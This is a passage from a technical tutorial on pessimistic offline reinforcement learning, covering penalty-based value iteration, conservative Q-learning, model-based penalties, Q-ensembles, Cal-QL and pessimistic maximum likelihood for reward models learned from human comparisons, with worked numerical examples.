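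The penalty Γ_h(s, a) must be large enough that, with a stated probability, it is at least the error in the estimated backup for all states, actions and steps at once. In the example, only the three second-step actions are uncertain. Hoeffding's inequality with an overall failure chance of 0.05 gives penalties of 0.069 for a and c and 1.55 for b. The lower bounds are 0.431 for a, 0 for b and 0.531 for c. These give L a value of 0.431 and R a value of 0.531, so the learner goes right.

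The proof of the general guarantee uses the three terms above. If the penalties are large enough, the estimated backup is within Γ of the true one. Subtracting Γ then gives a value that is never too high and at most 2Γ too low, so ι is always between 0 and 2Γ.

The spurious correlation is minus a sum of errors that are now all zero or positive, so it can no longer add to the loss. This is where the penalty does its work. The optimization error cannot add to it either, because the learner takes the action with the highest result. Only the intrinsic uncertainty remains, and it gives

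suboptimality ≤ 2 × (expected sum of Γ_h along the best policy's path)

In the example, the limit is 0.14, twice the penalty on c. The penalty of 1.55 on b does not affect the limit because the best policy never plays b. Jiang and Xie also show that the algorithm's value estimates are lower bounds on the learned policy's true value. Here the estimate is 0.531 and the true value is 0.6.

### A penalty based on features

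Penalties based on counts are little help when there are so many states that the data rarely contain the same one twice. For such problems, Jin and colleagues assume that d known features, written as a vector φ(s, a), describe each state and action, and that expected rewards and transition probabilities are linear in these features. The backup then becomes a regression. For every record at step h, the learner adds the reward to its estimated value of the next state and fits the total with a weighted sum of the features. The penalty is

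Γ_h(s, a) = β √( φ(s, a)ᵀ Λ_h⁻¹ φ(s, a) )

where Λ_h is the sum of φφᵀ over the records at step h, plus a constant λ times the identity matrix. The constant β scales the penalty and has nothing to do with the β in the KL penalty.

The square root measures how thinly the records cover the direction of φ. Suppose λ is 1, 99 records have the features (1, 0), and three have (0, 1). The root is 0.1 for an action with features (1, 0) and 0.5 for one with features (0, 1). It is 0.31 for an action with features (0.8, 0.6), which is not in the data, because the records of other actions provide some information about it. If every state-action pair has its own feature, the root is 1/√(N + λ), where N is the number of records of that pair, so the penalty again depends on counts.

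The root also has a Bayesian interpretation. With a normal prior on the weights, noise of variance 1 and λ = 1, it is the standard deviation of the prediction given the data. Jin and colleagues show that when the root is small, its square is about twice the information that one more record of the action would give about the weights. In online learning, the root serves as a bonus for exploring.

Jin and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, every algorithm's expected loss is at least a constant multiple of the sum of these roots along the best path. Their upper bound on the loss of pessimistic value iteration is larger by a factor of about β, which is of the order of dH if we ignore a logarithm. With 100 features and ten steps, dH is 1,000. Even if the unspecified constant in β were 1, the bound would exceed the highest possible total reward unless the roots averaged less than 1/2,000.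 When every state-action pair has its own feature, that requires about four million records of each pair on the best path. A variant reduces β to the order of √d·H by using a separate part of the data for each step, but each regression then has only 1/H of the records.

### Pessimism about a whole policy

A pointwise penalty, applied at every state and action, assumes the worst about each of them separately, but these worst cases may not be possible together. Suppose a policy's first action leads to state X or state Y with equal probability. The reward in each state is a weighted sum of two features, which are (1, 0) in X and (0, 1) in Y. All the second-step records come from a third state with features (½, ½), and there are enough of them to estimate its average reward, 0.5, almost exactly.

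The two weights must then add up to 1, so the policy's expected reward is 0.5. Considered separately, the reward in each state could be anything from 0 to 1, so the pointwise lower bound is 0 in both X and Y. Using these bounds gives the policy an estimated expected reward of 0, even though the two rewards cannot both be 0 when the weights add up to 1.

Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by taking the worst case once for each policy. They study problems without a fixed last step, in which a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, for some γ below 1. For each policy π, the learner keeps every candidate function f that nearly satisfies that policy's Bellman equation on the data:

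f(s, a) ≈ reward + γ f(next state, π)

Here f(next state, π) is the average of f over the actions π would take. To decide whether f is close enough, the learner computes its squared error in predicting the right-hand side and subtracts the smallest error that any candidate function achieves on the same targets. The subtraction removes the part of the error that comes from random outcomes, which no function could predict. If F(π) is the set of functions that remain, the learner chooses the policy with the highest value of

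minimum of f(s₀, π) over all f in F(π)

where s₀ is the initial state. In the example with X and Y, every remaining function has weights that add up to about 1, so the policy keeps its value of 0.5, apart from discounting.

The guarantee follows from the same argument as in the bandit. Each function in a comparison policy's set gives a value for that policy at the start, and the learned policy falls short of the comparison policy by at most the gap between the highest and lowest of these values. Jiang and Xie explain that, for linear features, pointwise penalties require data in every feature direction the comparison policy visits, while the whole-policy method requires data only in the direction of that policy's average features.

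The whole-policy method also needs weaker assumptions about the candidate functions. Subtracting a penalty can produce a function outside the candidate class, so pointwise methods usually require the class to contain the backup of every function. Xie and colleagues require it to contain, at least approximately, the value function of each policy under consideration and the backups of its own members (Bellman completeness).

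With linear features and a small set of actions, their bound requires about d times fewer records than Jin and colleagues' main theorem. Part of this gain is possible without the different kind of pessimism, because splitting the data by step gives the pointwise bound the same dependence on d, though this weakens the bound more as the number of steps grows.

Searching over all policies and all functions takes too much computation, so Xie and colleagues also propose a practical version called PSPI. It starts with a policy that chooses actions uniformly at random. In each round, it finds a function that has a small Bellman error and assigns the current policy a low value, then shifts the policy's probabilities toward the actions with high values under that function. After many rounds, it returns a random mixture of all the policies it has produced. PSPI's general bound shrinks only as n^(−1/5),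 where n is the number of records, so halving the bound takes 32 times as much data, compared with four times for the full search.

### How much data is needed

For problems with a limited number of states, later work largely settled how many records a learner needs to come within ε of the best policy. The answer depends on single-policy concentrability, C*, which now compares how often the best policy and the data reach each state and take each action there. With S states and H steps, the lower limit is of the order of

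H⁴ S C* / ε²

ignoring logarithms. Early pessimistic algorithms with Hoeffding penalties needed H² times as many. Shi, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, analysed algorithms that update Q-values directly, without first estimating the transition probabilities. The simple version also needed H² times too many records. A version that reduces the variance of the updates reached the limit, but only for an ε below about 1/H.

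Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reached the minimum number of records for every ε, using pessimistic value iteration with a penalty based on the estimated variance of the next state's value. This penalty is smaller where the outcome is predictable, whereas a Hoeffding penalty allows for the full range of possible later rewards at every step. With ten steps, 100 states, a C* of 2 and an ε of 1, the formula for the minimum gives two million records, compared with 200 million for the early algorithms. These figures leave out constants and logarithms, so only their ratio means much.

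No equally complete result exists for large problems where the learner must generalize with a class of functions. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) shows that a learner can fail even when the class is Bellman complete and contains the best policy's Q-function, and the data cover the best policy well. In the paper's example, the first action leads to one of two large groups of states. Both groups offer the same reward under the best policy, but the learner can tell from the data how to earn it in only one.

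Even though the learner knows the value of every state, it can't tell which first action is safe. To find out, it must detect a tiny difference in immediate reward or have enough data to see the same state twice. This doesn't contradict Xie and colleagues' guarantee, which requires the function class to represent the value function of every policy under consideration, not only the best one's. Liu and colleagues conclude that estimating values and choosing a safe policy are separate difficulties. Learning becomes possible under extra conditions, such as a clear gap in value between the best action and the next best.

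### When the data do not cover the best policy

Pessimism can still reject the best option, as it sometimes did in the bandit. If action b in the two-step example has a true mean of 0.9, the best policy goes left and plays b, but the pessimistic learner still goes right and earns 0.6. The guarantee bounds the learner's shortfall from the best policy by twice the penalty on b, which is 3.1 and too large to be useful.

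The bandit rule's fallback guarantee also holds for sequences of decisions. The learned policy does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, including the one that produced the data. With several steps, it may do much better than that policy, because coverage applies to single states and actions. A learner can combine a good first treatment from one patient's record with a good second treatment from another's, provided both patients reached the same state in between.

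A hospital considering replacing its current policy may not accept a guarantee of doing only slightly worse. Jiang and Xie describe a variant that ranks policies by their worst-case improvement over a reference policy. Because the reference policy's improvement over itself is always zero, the chosen policy's worst-case improvement is at least zero. The new policy is therefore no worse than the old one, as long as the true environment is among those the learner considers possible.

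Function classes can sometimes compensate for missing data. Xie and colleagues divide their error bound into a part for well-covered states and actions and a part for the rest. The second part is small if all the functions consistent with the data nearly agree on the poorly covered states and actions. This depends on the class being right, because the functions in a class that is too narrow can agree on a wrong value.

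### Neural networks

Both kinds of pessimism are practical to compute with linear features but harder to use with neural networks. A network can easily replace the regression in pessimistic value iteration, but it doesn't provide a reliable penalty for each state and action. Jiang and Xie report that a common workaround is to treat the outputs of the network's last layer as fixed features and apply the linear formula to them. PSPI needs no such penalty, but its search for a pessimistic function involves minimizing and maximizing at the same time, which is difficult to tune. Practical implementations replace that search with ordinary step-by-step value updates, but neither this nor the last-layer workaround keeps the theoretical guarantee.

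## How does conservative Q-learning lower values without computing a confidence bound?

The penalty in pessimistic value iteration has a formula because the features are fixed in advance. A neural network's features change throughout training, so the formula does not directly apply. Updating the network's value for one action also shifts its values for others.

Networks are also more prone to overestimation. In deep Q-learning, the learner trains a network to match Bellman targets, each of which includes the network's own value for the current policy's next action. The records constrain the network's output only at recorded actions. For other actions the network extrapolates, and the policy moves toward actions whose values are too high. Those values then enter the next round of targets, so the errors can compound. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues measured the effect in *Conservative Q-Learning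 for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), using data from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. A learner that used the lower of two networks' values, a standard precaution, still overestimated its policy's return by about 26 trillion.

### The objective and one update

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the method Kumar and colleagues proposed, doesn't estimate uncertainty at all. It adds a term to the training loss that pushes down high values in general and pushes up the values of recorded actions. The network minimizes

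α × average over recorded states of [ log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − mean Q of the recorded actions ]
\+ ½ × average squared Bellman error

The log-sum-exp is a smooth version of the maximum, so it depends mostly on the highest values. Its derivative with respect to one action's value is that action's softmax weight, exp Q(s, a) divided by the sum of exp Q over all actions. The derivative of the mean is the action's share of the records. The added term therefore changes each value in proportion to

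share of the records − softmax weight

Suppose a state has three actions. Action a supplies 90% of the records, b supplies 10%, and c has none. The true values of a and b are both 1, and the network has learned them correctly. It has no data on c but extrapolates a value of 2, so an ordinary learner would choose c. With α = 1 and a step size of 1, gradient descent gives these values:

| Action | Share of records | Value before | Softmax weight | After one step | After many steps |
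|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 | 1 | 0.21 | 1.69 | 1.13 |
| b | 0.1 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.89 | −0.16 |
| c | 0 | 2 | 0.58 | 1.42 | keeps falling |

One step puts a above c. Action b falls slightly even though it is in the data, because its share of the records is smaller than its softmax weight. The Bellman error has no effect on this first step, since a and b already match their targets, but afterwards it pulls both back toward 1. Nothing pulls c back, so if each action had its own entry in a table, c's value would fall forever, though more and more slowly. In a network, c shares weights with the other actions, which limits the fall.

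The value of a recorded action settles at

target − α × (softmax weight / share of the records − 1)

This formula depends on the action's share of the records but not on the number of records. If the shares and α stay the same, it gives the same result for ten records as for ten million, whereas a Hoeffding penalty would be a thousand times smaller for ten million. CQL avoids computing a confidence bound by leaving the adjustment for the number of records to α. Kumar and colleagues tuned α automatically for simulated robots and set it by hand for Atari games.

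### What the theorems bound

CQL's final estimate for action a is 1.13, above the true value of 1, so CQL does not give a lower bound for every action. Kumar and colleagues instead give a lower bound on the policy's expected value in each recorded state, which is the average of Q over the actions the policy takes. In the example, the softmax policy chooses action a 78% of the time and action b 22%. Its estimated value is 0.85, below its true value of 1, so the bound holds. For a policy that always chooses action a, the estimate is 1.13, which is too high.

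The main theorem covers the case where the added term lowers values in proportion to the probabilities of the policy under evaluation. If π(a) is the policy's probability of taking action a and p(a) is that action's share of the records, the reduction in a single state is

α Σₐ π(a) (π(a)/p(a) − 1)

The sum is the chi-squared divergence between the policy and the data, as *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. Over several steps, these reductions add up across the states the policy visits.

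The theorem assumes that the learner stores values in a table and that every action appears in the data for each recorded state. If α is also large enough for the reduction to outweigh the sampling error, the bound holds with high probability. With a hundred times as many records per state, the required α is ten times smaller. If the policy is identical to the one that produced the data, the reduction is zero, so no α is large enough to outweigh the sampling error.

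The full algorithm uses softmax weights that change along with Q. A separate theorem, which ignores sampling error, shows that the bound still holds if the actual policy stays close enough to the softmax policy. Kumar and colleagues therefore trained the policy more slowly than the Q-function. They also extended the main result to linear functions and some very wide networks, but left ordinary deep networks to future work.

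The learner can get a lower bound for every action by dropping the term that raises the values of recorded actions, but this makes the estimates much lower. On three Hopper datasets, this version underestimated the policy's return by 23 to 157, compared with 7 to 43 for CQL. The minimum estimate from ensembles of up to 20 networks was higher than the policy's return on all three datasets. These tests support the lower bound, but only for one simulated robot.

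### The original benchmark results

D4RL, a collection of offline datasets released in 2020, became the usual test for these methods. Most of its tasks involve simulated robots, and the scores are scaled so that a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100. Kumar and colleagues compared CQL with copying the recorded actions and with earlier methods, most of which kept the policy close to the data. They averaged each score over four training runs.

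| Dataset | CQL | Best earlier reinforcement learning method | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium-quality policy | 79.2 | 81.3 | 6.6 |
| Hopper, medium-quality policy | 58.0 | 47.6 | 29.0 |
| Hopper, random and expert runs mixed | 110.5 | 11.1 | 10.1 |
| Walker, random and expert runs mixed | 91.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| AntMaze, medium maze | 61.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AntMaze, large maze | 15.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
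| Robotic hand turning a pen, human data | 37.5 | 8.1 | 34.4 |

CQL's gains were largest on data that mixed good and bad behaviour. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot must reach a goal by combining parts of different recorded routes, which copying cannot do. CQL also did well on small samples of Atari data. With 1% of an earlier learner's records, it scored 14,012 on Q*bert, while the best alternative scored 384. With 10% of the records, it scored lower than one of the alternatives on two of the five games.

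Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, could not reproduce CQL's reported AntMaze scores despite extensive tuning. Later papers also list CQL's score on the medium-quality Hopper data as 86.6 instead of 58.0. The large gaps on mixed data are therefore more informative than differences of a few points.

### Subtracting a penalty from the reward

A learner can also use the records to train a model that predicts the next state and reward, and then practise inside that model. The policy may exploit the model's mistakes, however, by going where the predicted rewards are too high. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replace the predicted reward with

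r(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

where u estimates the model's error. If u is at least the true error and λ is large enough, no policy's return in the penalized model exceeds its true return. The learned policy then falls short of any other policy by at most 2λ times the expected (discounted) sum of u along the other policy's path through the model. The guarantee has the same form as the one for pessimistic value iteration.

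In practice, no such u is available for a neural network. MOPO trains several networks, each predicting a mean and a standard deviation for the next state, and uses the largest standard deviation as u. This differs from disagreement between models, which is how *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty in methods of this type. The largest standard deviation is high when every network correctly predicts the odds of a coin toss, even though more data would not help, and it can be low when the networks make confident but conflicting predictions. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure has no theoretical guarantee.

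*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) does use disagreement among four networks, measured as the largest distance between any two of their predictions of the next state. If that distance exceeds a threshold, the model moves the learner to a low-reward halting state, where it stays. In *MOPO*, Yu and colleagues argue for a gradual penalty instead, because it lets a policy take a few risky steps and return to familiar states. On 12 D4RL datasets, though, MOReL had an average score of 64.4, compared with 54.9 for CQL and 36.6 for MOPO.

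MOPO did especially badly on some data that included expert behaviour. On one such Hopper dataset, it scored 23.7, while copying scored 111.9. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also reports that MOPO often fails to recover expert performance when the data contain it.

The model is more useful when the task changes. Yu and colleagues took records of a simulated cheetah learning to run and changed the rewards to favour jumping. MOPO's return was 4,017, more than twice that of the best recorded run, which no model-free method beat. Without its penalty, MOPO still reached 2,971, so the model accounted for much of the gain. The penalty mattered far more in a second test, where a simulated ant had to run at an angle. MOPO reached 2,531 with the penalty and 14 without it. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement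 Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO's penalty to train policies for real robots.

### Taking the lowest of many Q-functions

In *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, An, Moon and colleagues (2021) trained N Q-functions from different random starting weights and used the lowest value for each action. The same precaution had failed badly with two networks, but they used many more. The networks mostly agree on recorded actions and differ on others, so the minimum penalizes unfamiliar actions more.

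If the networks' estimates are independent and normally distributed, the lowest is on average about 0.6 standard deviations below the mean with two networks, 1.5 with ten and 3.0 with 500. Adding networks therefore has nearly the same effect as using a stricter lower confidence bound, but the penalty grows slowly. Some Hopper datasets needed 200 to 500 networks, which helps explain why 20 were not enough in Kumar and colleagues' test.

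Across 18 D4RL datasets, the method averaged 84.5, compared with 73.7 for An and colleagues' own runs of CQL. They also trained a version whose networks respond differently to small changes in the action, so that their value estimates differ more just outside the data, where the ordinary ensemble's estimates were often too similar. This version averaged 85.2 with fewer than 50 networks on the Hopper tasks, and ran faster than CQL.

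Ghasemipour and colleagues found a flaw in how such ensembles usually learn. An and colleagues gave all the networks the same target, based on the lowest value any network assigned to the next action. When a network extrapolates, this penalty can raise a value instead of lowering it. Suppose the network extends a straight line through two recorded points, so that its value at a third, equally spaced point is twice the second value minus the first. If penalties lower the first value by 0.5 and the second by 0.1, the third rises by 0.3.

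The remedy is to train each network on its own targets and apply the penalty only when choosing actions. Each network then carries its own errors through the backups, and the learner subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation of the final values. Because a standard deviation cannot be negative, this penalty cannot become a bonus. Ghasemipour and colleagues proved that the bonus can occur in infinitely wide networks when they share targets that subtract one standard deviation. They also found it in 221 of 1,000 simulated problems with linear models.

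On AntMaze's two large-maze datasets, 64 independent networks scored 72.6 and 71.4. The best earlier scores were 39.6 and 47.5, from implicit Q-learning (IQL), which learns values using only recorded actions. Ensembles with shared targets failed completely on the harder mazes, although the code differed by only two lines. On simpler walking and running tasks like those An and colleagues used, four networks with a shared minimum did as well as four independent ones, but with 64 networks the shared version became much worse on 7 of 12 datasets.

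Independent networks do not provide a ready-made confidence bound either. Ghasemipour and colleagues subtracted four or eight standard deviations, which suggests that the spread between networks greatly understates their error. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that even networks trained on separate parts of the data vary too little. On most AntMaze datasets, the best-performing versions also included a CQL-style term. Such a term can be necessary when the data contain only expert behaviour, because networks trained without examples of bad actions can't predict how bad those actions would be. The large ensemble also trains at less than half of CQL's speed. Ensembles that share most of their weights need less compute, but they were unreliable in AntMaze.

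### When the values are too low

CQL can be too conservative because its penalty depends on each action's share of the records in a state. If a policy always takes an expert's action, and that action makes up half of the records, the value reduction in the main theorem is α. If the action makes up a tenth, the reduction is 9α, even if that tenth is 100,000 records and the action's value is known almost exactly. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* found that, on mixtures of random and expert data, CQL performed worse as the proportion of random data rose. A higher proportion of random data can also mean fewer expert records, so the penalty may not be the only cause.

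Values can also be too low without harming the policy, as long as the actions keep their ranking. The low values become a problem when the learner begins to collect new data. Suppose the offline policy's action is worth 10 but CQL values it at 2. If the learner tries a poor action and gets 4, that action looks better, and the policy shifts toward it. *Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) reports this pattern in CQL, whose performance dropped at the start of online training and recovered while its values rose to a realistic scale.

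In Cal-QL, a value function is calibrated if its estimate for the learned policy is at least the true value of some reference policy, usually the one that produced the data. The learner can estimate the reference policy's value from the recorded returns. Cal-QL changes one line of CQL so that it stops pushing an action's value down once that value falls below the reference value. In the example, if the reference policy is worth 6, the offline policy's action keeps a value of about 6 or more, so a result of 4 no longer looks attractive.

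Across 11 tasks, Cal-QL's average score rose from 44 before online training to 90 afterwards, while CQL's rose from 42 to 71 and IQL's from 50 to 69. When CQL was used for pretraining and the penalty was then removed, the average fell from 42 to 29. CQL and Cal-QL started with nearly equal scores, which suggests that calibration matters mainly for online training. Calibration made little difference on a dataset with broad coverage, where CQL's values were already on a reasonable scale.

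### Comparisons with simpler methods

Much recent work keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. ReBRAC, for example, penalizes the squared distance between the policy's actions and the recorded ones when training both the policy and the Q-function. *Flow Q-Learning* (2025) trains a policy to get high values while staying near a generative model of the recorded actions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) uses both methods as baselines, and *GoldenStart* (2026) compares its method with ReBRAC, IQL and Cal-QL.

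Conservative values remain competitive on the older benchmarks. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines them with targets computed over several steps. Its method matched or beat the strongest alternatives, including An and colleagues' diversified ensemble, on the medium-quality and expert datasets for D4RL's walking and running tasks. *Conservative Query and Adaptive Regularization for Offline RL Under Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) also reports an improvement over CQL, but its learner can query which actions are preferable, so it has more than the fixed data. *Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* (2026) applies the original CQL to choosing which health-insurance policy documents to retrieve, where trying out an untrained system would be unacceptable.

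Small differences between these methods' scores are hard to interpret because the scores also depend on training length and tuning. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) takes many of its baseline scores from earlier papers, whose training runs lasted between one and three million steps. *Adaptive Scaling of Policy Constraints for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists ReBRAC's best settings for D4RL, and the weight of the penalty used in training the policy varies a hundredfold between datasets. CQL's α and the size of an ensemble's penalty also need tuning. Researchers usually choose such settings by testing policies in the simulator, which is impossible with only a fixed dataset. Settings tuned for one reward function may also not suit another. *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (2025) found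 that ReBRAC's settings, tuned with the true rewards, had to be changed when the rewards were inferred from demonstrations.

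## How does pessimism work when the reward is learned from human comparisons?

The methods described so far learn from recorded rewards, but a reward model learns from annotators' choices between pairs of responses. Theorists usually treat the prompt as the situation and the whole response as a single action, which makes the problem a contextual bandit. Value estimates then don't have to be passed from one step to the next, but comparisons leave a different kind of uncertainty than recorded rewards do.

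### What comparisons leave unknown

Bradley-Terry probabilities depend only on differences between rewards, so comparisons alone can't give a finite lower bound on the reward of any single response. A pessimistic learner has to bound differences instead, such as how much better one response is than another.

How precisely the learner can estimate the difference in reward between two responses depends on the comparisons that link them. Suppose annotators compared P with Q 1,000 times and Q with R 16 times, but never compared P with R. If two responses are about equally good, the standard error of their estimated difference after m comparisons is about 2/√m, which gives 0.06 for P and Q and 0.50 for Q and R. The learner adds these two estimates to get the difference between P and R, and the standard error of that sum is also about 0.50. Although P appears in 1,000 comparisons, the precision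 of this estimate depends almost entirely on the 16 comparisons between Q and R. If no chain of comparisons links two groups of responses, and the responses share no features, the learner can't determine from the data which group is better.

### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, use such data to construct a lower bound. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, θᵀφ(s, a), where s is the prompt and a the response. For a language model, the features could be the output of the network without its last layer. The weight vector θ is unknown, but its entries must sum to zero and its length must be at most B.

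The method starts with an ordinary estimate of the weights, θ̂, which maximizes

sum over comparisons of log σ( θᵀ(winner's features − loser's features) )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). This is maximum likelihood, the same principle by which developers usually train reward models. The learner then measures coverage with the matrix

Σ = average over comparisons of x xᵀ

where x is the difference between the two responses' features. Σ is large in directions in which the compared responses often differed, and zero in directions in which they never did.

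The confidence set contains all weights θ that satisfy

√( (θ − θ̂)ᵀ (Σ + λI) (θ − θ̂) ) ≤ f

where λ is a small constant. With the right radius f, the set contains the true weights with probability at least 1 − δ. For each policy π, the learner finds the lowest value of θᵀ(φ̄(π) − v) over this set. Here φ̄(π) is the average of the features of the policy's responses, and v is a fixed reference vector. The learner chooses the policy for which this lowest value is highest.

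Because the set is an ellipsoid, the minimum has a closed form:

θ̂ᵀ(φ̄(π) − v) − f √( (φ̄(π) − v)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (φ̄(π) − v) )

This is an estimate minus a penalty. The formula ignores the separate limits on the weights, which can only raise the minimum. The penalty resembles the one in pessimistic value iteration, but uses differences between features instead of the features themselves. It also takes the worst case once for the whole policy, as Xie and colleagues' method does.

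The radius is

f = C √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² )

where n is the number of comparisons and C is an unspecified constant. If p is the chance that one response beats the other, γ is the smallest value that p(1 − p) can take, given the limits on the weights and features. It appears because lopsided comparisons carry little information. A response that wins nearly every time is clearly better, but the wins don't show by how much. The value of p(1 − p) is 0.25 for equal responses, 0.045 for rewards 3 apart and 0.0066 for rewards 5 apart. Allowing for differences of up to 5 instead of 3 therefore multiplies the number of comparisons that the theorem requires by about 46.

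Zhu and colleagues prove that the chosen policy's suboptimality is at most twice the best policy's penalty. The proof uses the three-part split from the bandit case, so only the coverage of the best policy's average features matters. With good coverage, the suboptimality shrinks as √(d/n), and they show that no method can improve this worst-case rate by more than a constant factor.

Annotators sometimes rank several responses at once. For InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF, OpenAI split each ranking of K responses into K(K − 1)/2 pairs, or 36 pairs for nine responses. Zhu and colleagues show that pessimism works both with these pairs and with the likelihood of the full ranking. The full-ranking likelihood uses the data more efficiently as the dataset grows, and in their simulations its advantage was larger with nine responses than with four.

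### What the reference vector does

Subtracting the same vector from every response's features changes the penalties but not the estimated reward differences. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with one prompt and two responses, A with features (1, 1) and B with features (1, 0). Every comparison between them has a feature difference of (0, 1) or (0, −1), so the data contain information about θ₂ but not θ₁.

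If v is (0, 0), the square root in A's penalty grows without limit as λ approaches zero, because A's features include the direction that no comparison covers. If v is B's features, only (0, 1) remains and the square root is at most 1. The reference also affects which response the learner picks. Suppose that λ is 0.01, f is 0.5, and A's estimated advantage over B is 0.3. With the estimate of θ₁ set to 0, the lower bounds are:

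| Reference vector | A's lower bound | B's lower bound | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −4.72 | −5.00 | A |
| B's features | −0.20 | 0 | B |
| A's features | 0 | −0.80 | A |

With the reference at (0, 0), both penalties come almost entirely from θ₁, which affects A and B equally. The penalties therefore nearly cancel, and the learner chooses the response with the highest estimated reward. With B as the reference, it picks A only if A is better than B under every set of weights in the confidence set. With A as the reference, it stays with A. So when the data don't show which response is better, a pessimistic learner keeps the reference, and the choice of v determines which response is treated as safe. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data for v.

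### A case where maximum likelihood fails

Zhu and colleagues also construct a problem in which the policy with the highest estimated reward remains suboptimal no matter how many comparisons there are. The problem has one prompt and four responses. The true weights are −1 for θ₁ and 0.1 for θ₂. A third feature is zero for every response and is included only so that the weights can sum to zero. Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between a₁ and a₂, and one is between a₂ and a₃.

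| Response | Features | True reward | Comparisons | Estimate for large n if a₂ beats a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1) | −0.9 | n − 1 | 1.46 |
| a₂ | (1, 0) | −1 | n | 1.36 |
| a₃ | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

θ₂ can be estimated well from the many comparisons between a₁ and a₂, because these responses differ only in the second feature. Only the single comparison between a₂ and a₃ gives evidence about θ₁. Although a₂ is worse than a₃ by one unit of reward, it wins that comparison 27% of the time. When it wins, the likelihood keeps rising with θ₁, so the estimate of θ₁ rises to about 1.36, the highest value allowed by the limit B = 2 on the length of the weight vector.

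The learner fails whenever its estimate of θ₁ is positive. Such an estimate puts a₁ above a₄ and a₂ above a₃, because the actions in each pair differ only in the first feature. The learner then chooses a₁ or a₂, whatever its estimate of θ₂, and loses 1 or 1.1 compared with a₄. The average loss with many comparisons is about 0.27, and further comparisons of a₁ and a₂ do not reduce it.

The theorem states a weaker bound, an expected loss of at least 0.1 for every n above 1. The written proof covers n above 500, but the argument also works for smaller n. The limit on the weights' length can make the estimate of θ₁ negative after a₂ wins, but only if a₁ wins nearly all of at least six comparisons with a₂. The chance of that is at most about 2%.

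The pessimistic learner can use a₃ as its reference because a₃'s features are all zero. With λ near zero, the square root in the penalty is √(n/(n − 1)) for a₄, which is close to 1, and √n for a₂. The radius f shrinks as 1/√n, so the penalty on a₄ shrinks at that rate, while the penalty on a₂ stays the same size as n grows. The penalty on a₁ is slightly larger than the one on a₂. The general guarantee then limits the learner's loss to a constant times 1/√n, with high probability.

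Once that limit is below 1, the learner chooses only between a₃ and a₄. It keeps a₃, with a loss of 0.1, until it has enough evidence that θ₂ is positive. With an ordinary one-sided 95% bound on θ₂, that would typically take about 1,100 comparisons. Zhu and colleagues simulated this problem with 10 to 500 comparisons, repeating each simulation 100 times. The pessimistic policy's loss shrank as the number of comparisons grew, but the ordinary policy's did not.

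The best response, a₄, never appears in a comparison, while a₁ appears in nearly all of them. A penalty based on how often each response appears, like the one in the bandit rule, would favor a₁ and a₂. The feature-based penalty favors a₄ because the comparisons between a₁ and a₂ also measure the difference between a₄ and a₃.

Testing the reward model's accuracy would not reveal the problem either. When a₂ wins and n is large, the model still ranks a₁ and a₂ correctly, so it is right about n − 1 of the n compared pairs. It would therefore look almost perfect on new comparisons drawn in the same proportions.

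### From the example to real reward models

In this example, the reward is linear, the features are known, and annotators choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. One unlucky comparison is therefore enough to cause the failure if the policy's choice depends on it, even with a well-designed reward model and unbiased annotators.

The failure persists as n grows because the data still contain only one comparison between a₂ and a₃. If 1% of the comparisons were between these two responses, a dataset of 10,000 would include 100 of them. The worse response would almost never win half of those, so maximum likelihood would almost always choose correctly. The example is still relevant to language models because a model can write far more kinds of response than annotators can compare. Some kinds will have few or no comparisons however large the dataset becomes.

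Zhu and colleagues connect their result to the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured. Rarely compared features could explain part of that overoptimization. The reward may also not be a weighted sum of the model's features, in which case the confidence set offers little protection. The set only measures uncertainty about which weights fit best, so with enough data it shrinks around those weights even if they describe people's preferences badly.

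This could happen with answer length. Suppose longer answers are better within the range that annotators saw, and the linear model estimates a gain of 0.2 for every extra 100 words. If length varied often in the comparisons, the penalty might be only 0.05 per 100 words beyond the reference. The lower bound, which is the estimate minus the penalty, then rises by 0.15 per 100 words without limit, so the pessimistic learner also favors ever longer answers.

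The formula also requires fixed features, and Zhu and colleagues leave open the problem of finding a valid bound for features that change slowly. For neural networks, they suggest approximations such as CQL, or keeping the policy close to its starting point. They also assume that the policy fully maximizes its objective, but in practice developers fine-tune an existing model, and the fine-tuning may end well short of the maximum.

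### General reward classes

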